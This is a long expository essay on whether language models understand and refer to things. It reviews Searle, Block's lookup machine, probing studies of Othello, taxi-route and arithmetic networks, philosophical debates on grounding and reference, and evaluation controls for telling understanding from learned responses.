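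The second objection is that processing symbols by their form can capture their meaning. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, which they learn from how people use the words. Arithmetic on these lists can reflect relations between meanings. If you take the list for "king", subtract "male" and add "female", the nearest word is "queen". Someone who thinks that meaning is use will count this as grasping part of the meaning. Searle could reply that the man in the room might do the same arithmetic without learning what a queen is.

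Searle held that understanding requires causal powers equal to those of the brain, but he admitted that we have no clear idea how the brain produces understanding. Until we do, nobody can examine a machine to find out whether it has these powers.

### A machine with every answer on file

Ned Block's 1981 objection is narrower and harder for ability-based accounts to answer. In his thought experiment, programmers write out every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, and a machine stores them all. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the present one has and types the next line. This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test. It would give the right answer about the mug after the talk about cricket, and it could say what would happen to the mug if the shelf collapsed. But it wouldn't work anything out, because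 the programmers did all the thinking in advance. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its responses as well as on what they are.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Even if the judge had only ten sensible things to type at each turn, a conversation of 100 turns could go in 10<sup>100</sup> different ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block accepted that the machine was impractical, but said that his argument needed it only to be logically possible. If understanding *is* the ability to respond sensibly, then anything with that ability understands, including a machine that could never be built.

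The reply does show that a machine small enough to exist cannot be getting all its answers from a table if it does well in a long, unrestricted conversation. Its behaviour is therefore good evidence that something more interesting than lookup is happening inside, but that behaviour is not a criterion in Wittgenstein's sense.

Human conversation is finite too, and a table that covered a lifetime of it would be no better a candidate for understanding than one that covered an hour. This answers another possible defence of the ability-based account, which is that the machine cannot reply after the hour is up, whereas real understanding has no such limit.

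Block's objection lapses if a machine computes its answers in a suitable way instead of looking them up, whereas Searle's does not.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues compare two much smaller systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measured distances for a limited set of times, such as 1 second and 2 seconds. EQUATION uses the formula

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

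where $d$ is the distance, $t$ is the time and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. On a particular test, LOOK-UP is right 83 per cent of the time and EQUATION 76 per cent. EQUATION can do worse on times that are in the table because the formula ignores air resistance, which affected the real objects that somebody measured.

Suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds, and someone asks how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds. EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres. LOOK-UP gives no answer. Its designer could have it average the entries on either side, 19.6 metres for 2 seconds and 44.1 for 3. It would then answer 31.9 metres, which is not far off. But averaging is a crude rule about how distance depends on time, so LOOK-UP would no longer be just a table.

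LOOK-UP's lead depends on which questions are in the test. If EQUATION is also right 76 per cent of the time on new questions, it will score higher than LOOK-UP once slightly more than one question in twelve is about a time missing from the table. EQUATION can also handle different conditions. On the Moon, where $g$ is about 1.6, the object would fall about 5 metres in 2.5 seconds. A table of measurements made on Earth would not contain that answer, however many it held.

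| Account | Verdict on the pair |
|---|---|
| Ability-based, judged by the test score alone | LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, by 83 to 76 |
| Ability-based, judged by performance on new cases | EQUATION understands them better, because it can answer for 2.5 seconds |
| Model-based | EQUATION understands them better, because it represents how distance depends on time |
| With a requirement about history | LOOK-UP has a direct link to real falling objects if its entries are real measurements, but this earns it credit for only a narrow target; EQUATION's history is unspecified |
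| With a requirement about experience | No verdict, since nothing about the pair indicates whether either has any experience |

An ability-based account can therefore favour EQUATION, provided that it treats the test as a sample of a wider ability, but its proponents must then specify how wide that ability is. EQUATION's success with steel balls does not show that it understands falling objects in general. Further tests would help, but so would inspecting the formula, which has no term for air resistance and so will give wrong answers for a feather.

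Model-based accounts have the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues imagine a person who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation, even though researchers find information corresponding to the law in his brain. We might hesitate to say that he understands the law, because the information has so little effect on what he does. A popular definition of a *world model* avoids this by requiring a representation both to preserve the structure of some part of the world and to affect behaviour. But as Chen and colleagues note, requiring an effect on behaviour may implicitly add an ability-based requirement.

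### A board that the model never saw

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) set out to refute a common picture of language models as practical approximations of Block's machine that rely on memorised text and superficial statistics. Researchers can check this picture by looking inside a model. As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations alone, such as whether a particular square of a game board is occupied.

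*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs. Trapped discs change colour, and a single move can trap many, so a list of the moves does not directly show what is on the board. Li and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move written as one of 60 symbols. The network never received a board or any rules. In terms of the mug example, the board was an unseen object.

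The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for similar probes on an untrained network. But these probes were fairly powerful and simpler ones did badly, so the probes, rather than the network, might have been computing the state of the board. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes succeed if they are trained to label pieces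 "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network had represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe showed a board with one disc altered, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The method worked just as well with boards that could never arise in a real game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises this and later work as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

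### Present but idle

A representation that researchers can decode may still play no part in behaviour. A shopper can carry a complete list in her coat pocket and never look at it. Anyone who found the list would learn what she needed, but would be wrong to conclude that it was guiding her. Some information will also survive in a network whether or not anything depends on it. Probes did better than guessing even on the untrained Othello network, which could not play.

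*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023), a study at MIT, shows how much probes can reveal without an intervention. Jin and Rinard trained a network on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid of 64 squares, with commands such as "move" and "turn left". Before each program, the training text gave five starting grids and the five finishing grids the program would produce from them, but never the grids in between. By the end of training, the network could write a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new pairs of starting and finishing grids.

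As the network wrote each command, probes predicted the robot's position and direction at that point, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. Their combined score was between 63 and 82 per cent, depending on how powerful the probe was. But the network might have kept only a list of the commands so far, while the probe learned to compute their effects, so these scores alone did not show that the network represented the robot.

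Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In the other, every command got a new meaning, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes to find the robot's new path in the old activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. With a probe of medium power, the score fell from 79.1 per cent to 76.7 when left and right were swapped, and to 66.7 when every command changed. With the most powerful probe, it fell by only 1.7 and 6.2 percentage points, perhaps because such a probe can work out more of the path itself.

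The experiment is good evidence that the network represented something about the robot's path, although weaker evidence than the 92.4 per cent might suggest. It does not show that the network used the representation to write its programs. In the MIT News article *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard said that the results were consistent with the network using it, but that the experiments were not designed to test this.

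### A taxi with a good map

Behaviour can also make a network look worse inside than it is. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. Some networks learned from the shortest routes and others from random ones. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns they predicted were legal.

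Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves prove little. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the position and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. They wanted a test that such a program would fail. If two routes bring the taxi to the same corner with the same destination, any legal way to continue from one must also be legal from the other. The network trained on random wandering met this condition only about half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes met it 10 per cent of the time.

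They also tried to draw the street map that the networks' routes implied. Even for the network trained on random wandering, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's own errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network did not simply have a good map and make occasional mistakes.

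Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same network and found a good map. For 99.6 per cent of about 4,500 intersections, the researchers could identify the taxi's position from the network's activity at least nine times out of ten. A probe for the streets correctly identified the next intersection for 89 per cent of legal moves from intersections left out of the probe's training.

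The network also used these patterns. Beckmann and colleagues replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would have been right from the false position. It never chose that move without the change, and chose it in only 8 per cent of cases when they used the pattern for a random intersection. They also found a separate "compass" that indicated the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

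The strange map arose because the network sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. Its patterns for different intersections overlap, so when the signal for the right intersection is weak, the signal for a wrong one can replace it. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. The confusion causes errors mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination, which almost never appeared in training. Vafa and colleagues placed their artificial errors at random, so they could not have reproduced this clustering. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout the ride, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

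In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, the network was competent at representing Manhattan, but it performed badly because it had difficulty keeping track of its position. Its errors can fairly be discounted when asking whether it has a map, but not when asking whether it can navigate, because navigation requires keeping track of position.

That explanation does not apply to the network trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of its intersections. Vafa and colleagues had already found that the two networks behaved differently. When they replaced 1 per cent of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The other network still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when they replaced half the turns. So behaviour on detours distinguished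 the network with the better map, although it could not show why that network sometimes failed.

### A table that turns into a rule

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding that a language model might have, each with its own sign inside the network. *Conceptual* understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. Their example is a pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. They require such a pattern to be specific to the bridge and to affect what the model does. This one passed, since the model's output identified it as the bridge when researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects things into facts and can track changes, as the Othello network does with its board. *Principled* understanding replaces a collection of facts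 with a rule that covers them.

Their main example of a rule comes from another experiment by Nanda and colleagues, in which a network in effect started as LOOK-UP and became EQUATION. It learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers, which works like the hours on a clock. On this circle 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 goes once round and 13 further. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly 100 per cent of new sums right.

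Inside, the researchers found that the network had come to treat each number as an angle. The number $a$ becomes the angle $\alpha = 360^\circ \times a/113$, and $b$ becomes $\beta$ in the same way. To add the numbers, the network combines the two rotations using standard formulas such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

The network needs no special step for going past 113, because a full turn leads back to the start. With only one circle, 12 and 14 would score nearly as well as 13, so the network uses five circles that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

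At different stages of training, the researchers also switched off either the parts that did the rotations or everything else. They found that the rule formed gradually while the network was still relying on memorised answers. Its score on new sums rose sharply only later, as the memorised answers faded, so for a time a purely behavioural test would have missed a rule that was already there.

Larger models rarely replace one method with another so neatly. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work side by side. To add 36 and 59, one Claude model combines an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits to get 95. Some models have one mechanism that handles the logical form of an argument correctly and another that responds to its content. The second can override the first, so these models are more likely to reject a valid argument if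 its premises are silly. Even the Othello network seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board towards the end of a game, when methods that take less computation are enough.

A model that correctly says where the green mug is might therefore be keeping track of the kitchen the user described, guessing from where people usually keep mugs, or doing both. To find out, researchers could locate the model's record of the kitchen, change it so that the mug is in the sink, and see whether the model's answers about the shelf and the washing-up change to match. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas took a step in this direction in 2021 by probing language models that they had trained further on simple texts about changing situations. According to Kenneth Li and colleagues, the three found that the models encoded the state of the situation at least weakly. If the kitchen experiment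 worked, it would satisfy most ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding, but not Searle, whose man in the room could do the altered arithmetic just as well without knowing that it concerned a mug.

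## Can a system that has never perceived anything talk about things?

A text-only model has never perceived an object, whereas the dolphins, dogs and infants in the experiments on absent objects had all perceived plenty of other objects. Suppose a user tidying a real kitchen types each step to such a model, which keeps an inventory. The user types "Put the green mug on the shelf", and the model replies that the shelf now holds two bowls and the green mug. If the word "mug" in that reply is not about mugs, the reply is not a true or false statement about the kitchen, and it makes little sense to ask whether the model understood an instruction about a mug.

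The reply certainly seems to be about a mug. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) observes that language models answer questions about people, laws and fictional characters, and can distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas.

Philosophers call the relation between a word and the thing it is about *reference*, and they distinguish what a word refers to from what a speaker refers to. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives the example of a neighbour who says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a dog that is a wolfhound. She is referring to the wolfhound, even though the word "deerhound" doesn't refer to it. Most of the debate about language models concerns what their words refer to, if anything. A model's word "mug" might refer to mugs even if the model, unlike the neighbour, has nothing in mind.

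### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something to the computer itself, not only to the people who read them. This *symbol grounding problem* restates Searle's Chinese Room objection in a form that allows for a remedy. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters, never to a horse or a cup. Unlike this learner, scholars who have deciphered ancient languages from texts alone already spoke a language and knew a good deal about the world.

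Harnad's remedy was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A system that can pick out horses and stripes by their appearance can attach the words "horse" and "stripes" to them. If someone then tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. So a word for an unseen object can be grounded if it can be defined using words for things the system has perceived. The person on the telephone has never seen the green mug, but she has seen mugs and green things. A text-only model has no words grounded in perception that it could use to define others.

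Language models compute with vectors, or long lists of numbers, instead of the symbols that Harnad had in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that his question still applies to these models, but that people have used "grounding" for five different things. Cojocariu (2026) lists them in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*. Sensorimotor grounding connects a representation to sensory or motor representations, relational grounding to other linguistic representations, communicative grounding to the common ground that speakers build up between them, epistemic grounding to a body of knowledge, and referential grounding to the thing in the world that it represents.

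A text-only model has plenty of relational grounding, since it links "mug" to "coffee", "handle" and "dishwasher". Coelho Mollo and Millière hold, and Cojocariu agrees, that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Sensorimotor grounding doesn't answer it because an image of a mug inside a system is another representation, and something still has to make that representation refer to a mug.

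### An octopus on the telegraph line

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against text-only models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where "NLU" stands for natural language understanding. They define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language, which they take to be the speaker's communicative intent:

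$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and $M$ contains the pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ can convey $i$. Understanding an expression means getting from $e$ to $i$. When the user types the instruction about the mug, $e$ is the sentence and $i$ is what the user wants, which involves a particular mug and shelf. Training text contains expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from text cannot learn $M$.

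"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island and knows no English at first, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. After listening for long enough, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A says. One day it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

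The octopus can handle small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the building instructions, and asks how well it works and how to improve it. The octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It might still pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", since B used to say such things when A talked about ropes and nails. Bender and Koller argue that if A accepts this reply, it is because A supplies all of its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Praise won't help here, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller tried a similar request on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies would not have helped someone in A's position.

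The story contains two claims, which have fared very differently. The first is a behavioural prediction that a system trained only on form will fail at requests like A's. The second is a claim of principle that form alone cannot yield meaning, however well the system behaves.

The prediction has turned out wrong for language models. Today's chatbots answer the bear request with usable advice, such as backing away slowly instead of running, standing tall and shouting, and jabbing at the bear's face with the longest stick if it attacks. They can also suggest improvements to a coconut catapult. Many of them learned from images as well as text, but the original ChatGPT of 2022 worked with text alone and could already give this kind of help.

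The bear question is not a hard test for a language model, though. The octopus had heard only two castaways chatting, but the web is full of advice from people who have met bears, so a model could answer with a learned response. The catapult question is harder because the user can keep changing the design and ask what happens if the rope is wet or if eggs replace the coconuts.

None of this refutes Bender and Koller's principle, which did not depend on how good the answers were. But either useful answers about bears and catapults require meaning, in which case models have learned meaning from text, or they don't, in which case the octopus test was never a test for meaning. Bender and Koller could say that modern chatbots have learned from more than form, because human raters have judged their answers, and a rating carries some information about what people want. That would save the principle,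 but it would no longer apply to the chatbots most people use.

### Parrots and useful fictions

Other critics focus on what a model lacks when it produces a sentence. In 2021 Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", arguing that they produce text without communicative intent. The philosopher Fintan Mallory regards the idea that chatbots produce meaningful text as a useful fiction. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, name Gary Ostertag and Lisa Miracchi Titus as others who deny that the output means anything.

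On such views, the kitchen inventory gets its meaning only from the user who reads it. Even if it were perfectly reliable and the user found the mug every time, a critic of this kind would have no reason to change her mind, because she never said that the text would be useless.

### Luke's text message

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the same sentence might appear. At a picnic, ants happen to form a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this, but the ants have not said anything.

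To explain the difference, Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in holding that a word's history can fix its reference. Luke got the name "Peano" from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. This view is a form of *externalism*, because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head. Luke's beliefs can't explain the difference, because all he has ever read about Peano is one false sentence. If his beliefs fixed the reference, his word "Peano" would refer to Gödel, since Gödel is the person they fit.

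Words for kinds of thing work in a similar way. Plenty of people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both use "water" in the same situations, but the word refers to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If Putnam is right, we can't tell what a word refers to from how speakers use it unless we also consider where the word came from.

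Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to the argument that a model receives nothing but form. Its training text also has a history, whether or not the model has access to that history, and the word "mug" came from people who drank out of mugs. Whether the model can talk about mugs depends on whether it belongs to the speech community, as Luke does and the ants do not.

They leave open whether such a system can talk about things, though they find the usual reasons for saying no unconvincing. One reason is that a speaker must intend her words to refer. Requiring an explicit intention is too strict, since small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities. Some implicit intention to use words as others do may be necessary, and it is hard to say whether a model could have one.

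Mandelkern and Linzen end with an imaginary man, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with other people is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He somehow learns to use it, and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that Izzy's words refer to things he has never perceived. If they are right, reference does not require perception. The case is less helpful for judging language models, because Izzy is a human who wants something, and that may be why we are ready to accept him as a speaker.

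### Training in place of intention

Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that models' words refer even if models have no mental states. The main obstacle is Kripke's view that a name passes from one person to another only if the hearer intends to use it for the same person as the speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so his use of the name does not join the chain that leads back to the emperor.

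Koch separates learning a name from using it later. People use familiar names without forming any intention about what the names refer to, so later uses require only that the speaker doesn't intend to change the reference. A system with no intentions meets this condition automatically. Learning a name requires something to ensure that the learner will go on using it as others did. In people this is an intention, but Koch argues that pretraining has the same effect in a language model, because it adjusts the model until it uses words as the training text does, which rules out cases like the aardvark. Mallory had objected that a machine does not intentionally repeat the words in its training text. Koch replies that Kripke needed the intention only to secure continuity, which training also secures.

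He extends the argument from names to words for kinds, such as "tiger" and "water", including social kinds such as "money". People can introduce such a word by pointing to samples and applying it to everything of the same type. "Mug" would qualify if mugs are a reasonably objective type, but they are a less clear case than tigers because the border between mugs and cups is vague.

Koch also allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message for the length of one conversation. "The green mug" could work the same way. The model would get the word "mug" from its training text and the link to a particular mug from the user, much as the person on the telephone gets that link from the caller. If the user has only imagined the kitchen, there is no mug for anyone's words to refer to.

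Green accepts Koch's conclusion but not his argument, which relies on the claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts do. A person can call a beach ball red because she sees that it is, which a text-only model can't do. Koch could reply that he needs only the reference of "red" to carry over, not everything that people do with the word. Green's complaint about the scope of the theory is harder to answer, because an account of names and kinds does not cover words like "not", "every" and "might", which don't refer to anything.

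Green's alternative borrows the idea of a *phatic act* from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A speaker performs one by producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, whether or not the speaker knows what they mean. Someone who doesn't speak Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and it may be true. If dust settled into the same letters, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so on this account they produce real words with their usual meanings. Green deliberately avoids the question of whether the models understand those words.

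### Who is Marion Starlight?

If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and triggers it, the name on the copies still refers to the poet. Lederman and Mahowald call this *derivative* reference, because it depends on an original written by someone with beliefs and intentions. They ask whether language models might refer in the same general way, which would make them more like libraries than librarians.

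An obvious difficulty is that models write new sentences. If a program picked words at random from a library and happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that each word would mean something but the sentence would not, any more than a sentence written in sand by the wind. Reliable grammar wouldn't give the sentence meaning, because a grammatical sentence can be nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Green's appeal to grammar may therefore show that a model's words have meaning, but not that its sentences do.

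Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model's sentences inherit meaning if the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. A model that learns from intelligible text should produce intelligible text, and one that learns from gibberish should produce gibberish. Modern models pass this test, so the sentence about the two bowls and the green mug would be meaningful even if nobody had written it before.

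Names that a model invents are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but the model's training text never used it for him, so the model had no earlier use to copy. In another version of the task, the model also creates the things it names. It has to draw a picture out of keyboard characters, name the picture's parts and describe the picture using those names.

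If models have no intentions, the reference of "Marion Starlight" must come from people in some other way, and Lederman and Mahowald consider who they might be:

- *The raters.* A model that had received no human feedback could probably do the task well enough too.
- *The developers.* The same network might have come from a team that only wanted to measure how probable sentences are.
- *The user.* She may have intended the new name to refer to someone, but a program that generates random requests might have produced the same one by chance.
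- *The reader.* This is the most promising candidate, but it lets in too much. A frog that had evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before rain would count as using an English word.

The problem disappears if models do have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this is less extravagant than it sounds on a view called *interpretationism*, which they trace to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. The resulting predictions must be accurate, cover a wide range of situations and be easy to derive. A desire to fall does not explain an apple's behaviour in this sense, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has that desire. A desire for coffee does explain a person's behaviour, and it also lets us predict that she will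 not want more after drinking a lot but may want some again tomorrow.

Lederman and Mahowald count the new names as some evidence, but not proof, that models have intentions, and they have some sympathy with people who deny that such names refer. The picture task also provides only limited evidence about real mugs. If a text-only model draws a mug out of brackets and dashes, calls the handle "Bim" and makes Bim larger on request, it is dealing with an object made of text, the only kind of object it has contact with.

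### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière focus on a model's internal states, and consider its outputs only because those states help produce them. They set two conditions for a state to be about something. First, the state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long and indirect chain. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying this information helped the system persist or reproduce. For a model, persisting or reproducing means that the state survives training.

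Text-only models can meet the first condition because people's writing carries information about the world they live in. Human readers learn about quarks and ancient cities in a similar way, though unlike a text-only model, they don't learn everything that way. To explain how models could meet the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point mainly to the training that follows pretraining. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, its success depends on how the world is, so training preserves states that carry the relevant information. A state preserved because it led to correct answers about what mugs can hold would be a good candidate for being about mugs. They also suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough, as when a network learns a board game from lists of moves.

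Such a state might not correspond to the human concept of a mug. It could, for example, group mugs with certain bowls because that helped with prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously. They also emphasise that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. Wolfgang Stegemann commented on their article that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. They can therefore agree with him about understanding and still say that a model's word "mug" is about mugs. Cojocariu is not satisfied by their two conditions and maintains that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

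### Where the parties part

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts most of these views into five positions by distinguishing two kinds of semantics. *Inferential* semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, such as how "she bought a car" implies "she bought a vehicle". *Referential* semantics concerns the relation between text and the world.

Searle, Bender and Koller deny that models have either inferential or referential semantics. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill grant them inferential semantics but not referential. Søgaard considers this disagreement smaller than it seems. Models draw far too many correct inferences about new text to have memorised them all, and he suspects that people who call this ability "syntax" mean much the same thing as people who call it inferential semantics.

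The third position is that a rich enough web of inferences also gives words reference. One piece of evidence is that researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary from two models trained on different languages by aligning their vectors, without any example translations. They have found similar matches between models trained on text and models trained on images, so the vector for "mug" might pick out pictures of mugs. Philosophers have objected since the 1920s that such matches are trivial, because with enough freedom one can match almost anything with anything. Søgaard replies that the models' fixed measure of distance between vectors removes that freedom. But the matches connect words only to pictures of mugs, not to mugs themselves, so he claims only *weak* referential semantics, which relates words to some representation of the world.

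Externalists such as Mandelkern, Linzen and Koch hold the fourth position. Søgaard argues against them by imagining two models that have both learned to complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One associates "door" with "slams" and the other, wrongly, with "Benny". Both learned from the same text, so the word's history cannot explain why the first model seems to understand "door" better. An externalist could reply that this history was meant to explain reference, not understanding, since Luke understands next to nothing about Peano and still refers to him.

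According to the fifth position, only chatbots refer, because they have been trained on feedback from people. Søgaard attributes this view to Patrick Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière, although it fits Coelho Mollo and Millière only loosely now that they allow that text prediction alone can produce reference. He imagines a model already so good at conversation that training on feedback changes none of its parameters. The model's words would then refer after the training but not before, even though the model is the same. Søgaard finds this absurd, but it should not trouble anyone who accepts that history can fix reference, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is worthless because of where it came from.

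Søgaard takes a sixth position, that both structure and history can supply reference, with structure more natural for colour words and history for proper names. The table shows what each view implies about the kitchen inventory.

| View | Does "the green mug" in the model's reply refer to the mug in the kitchen? | Could behaviour show it? |
|---|---|---|
| No semantics (Searle; Bender and Koller) | No | No, because a system could give all the right answers without reference |
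| Inferential semantics only (Piantadosi and Hill) | No, though "mug" has a meaning through its links to other words | No; good inferences show only the links |
| Reference through structure | "Mug" refers at least weakly to mugs in general; the user's description would have to pick out this one | Only as evidence that the model has the right structure |
| Reference through history (Koch; tentatively Mandelkern and Linzen) | Yes, if the model has joined the chain | Not on its own, because the history of the words decides |
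| Reference through further training (Butlin; loosely Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Yes, if the training was of the right kind | Only as evidence; how the model was trained matters as well |
| Structure and history together (Søgaard) | Yes, with the same reservation about weak reference | Only as evidence |
| Phatic acts (Green) | Yes, through the ordinary meanings of the words | Yes, because sensitivity to grammar shows in behaviour |
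| Interpretationism (discussed by Lederman and Mahowald) | Yes, if beliefs and intentions about the mug explain the model's behaviour well | Yes, but it takes a broad pattern of behaviour and not a single reply |

Interpretationism comes closest to making behaviour a criterion in Wittgenstein's sense, but it need not attribute beliefs to every machine that fools people. Lederman and Mahowald argue that interpretationists would deny that ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s, had beliefs even if it passed an hour-long Turing test, because treating it as a look-up table would predict its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it. Block's imaginary machine is a harder case for them because its table is too large for anyone to use to predict anything. Attributing beliefs to it might therefore be the best explanation available, even though the machine works nothing out.

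The externalist views have the opposite difficulty, because they make reference too easy to achieve for it to count as understanding. Suppose an apprentice gardener who can't tell elms from beeches hears the instruction "Water the beech", repeats it correctly and waters the elm. His word "beech" still refers to beeches, but he lacks some knowledge about them, as a few questions or a walk round the garden would reveal.

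## How do evaluations tell understanding from a learned response?

An evaluation of a language model needs cases where a learned response could produce a wrong answer. For comparison, suppose an apprentice gardener who can't tell elms from beeches is asked to water the beech. If it is the only tree in the garden, he will water the right one and nobody will notice the gap in his knowledge, but if there is also an elm, he may water that instead. Designers of an evaluation guess which cues a learned response would rely on, change those cues, and check whether the model's answers are still right.

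Suppose a text-only model reads "The green mug is on the shelf. Tom moves it to the sink and puts a bowl on the shelf. Where is the mug?" and answers that the mug is in the sink. The table shows five ways to check that answer. Testers can also ask a multimodal model a question about an image after removing the image.

| Control | Version for the mug | What a correct answer makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
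| A question kept out of training | A new story, written after the model's training ended | The model recalled the answer to this very question |
| One rule changed | In this kitchen, anything put in the sink jumps straight back to where it was | The model gave the usual result of moving something |
| Invented words | "The dax is on the blick. Tom moves it to the fep." | The model relied on associations between words such as "mug" and "sink" |
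| Rewording | "Tom put a bowl on the shelf after moving the green mug from there to the sink." | The model relied on one way of phrasing the story |
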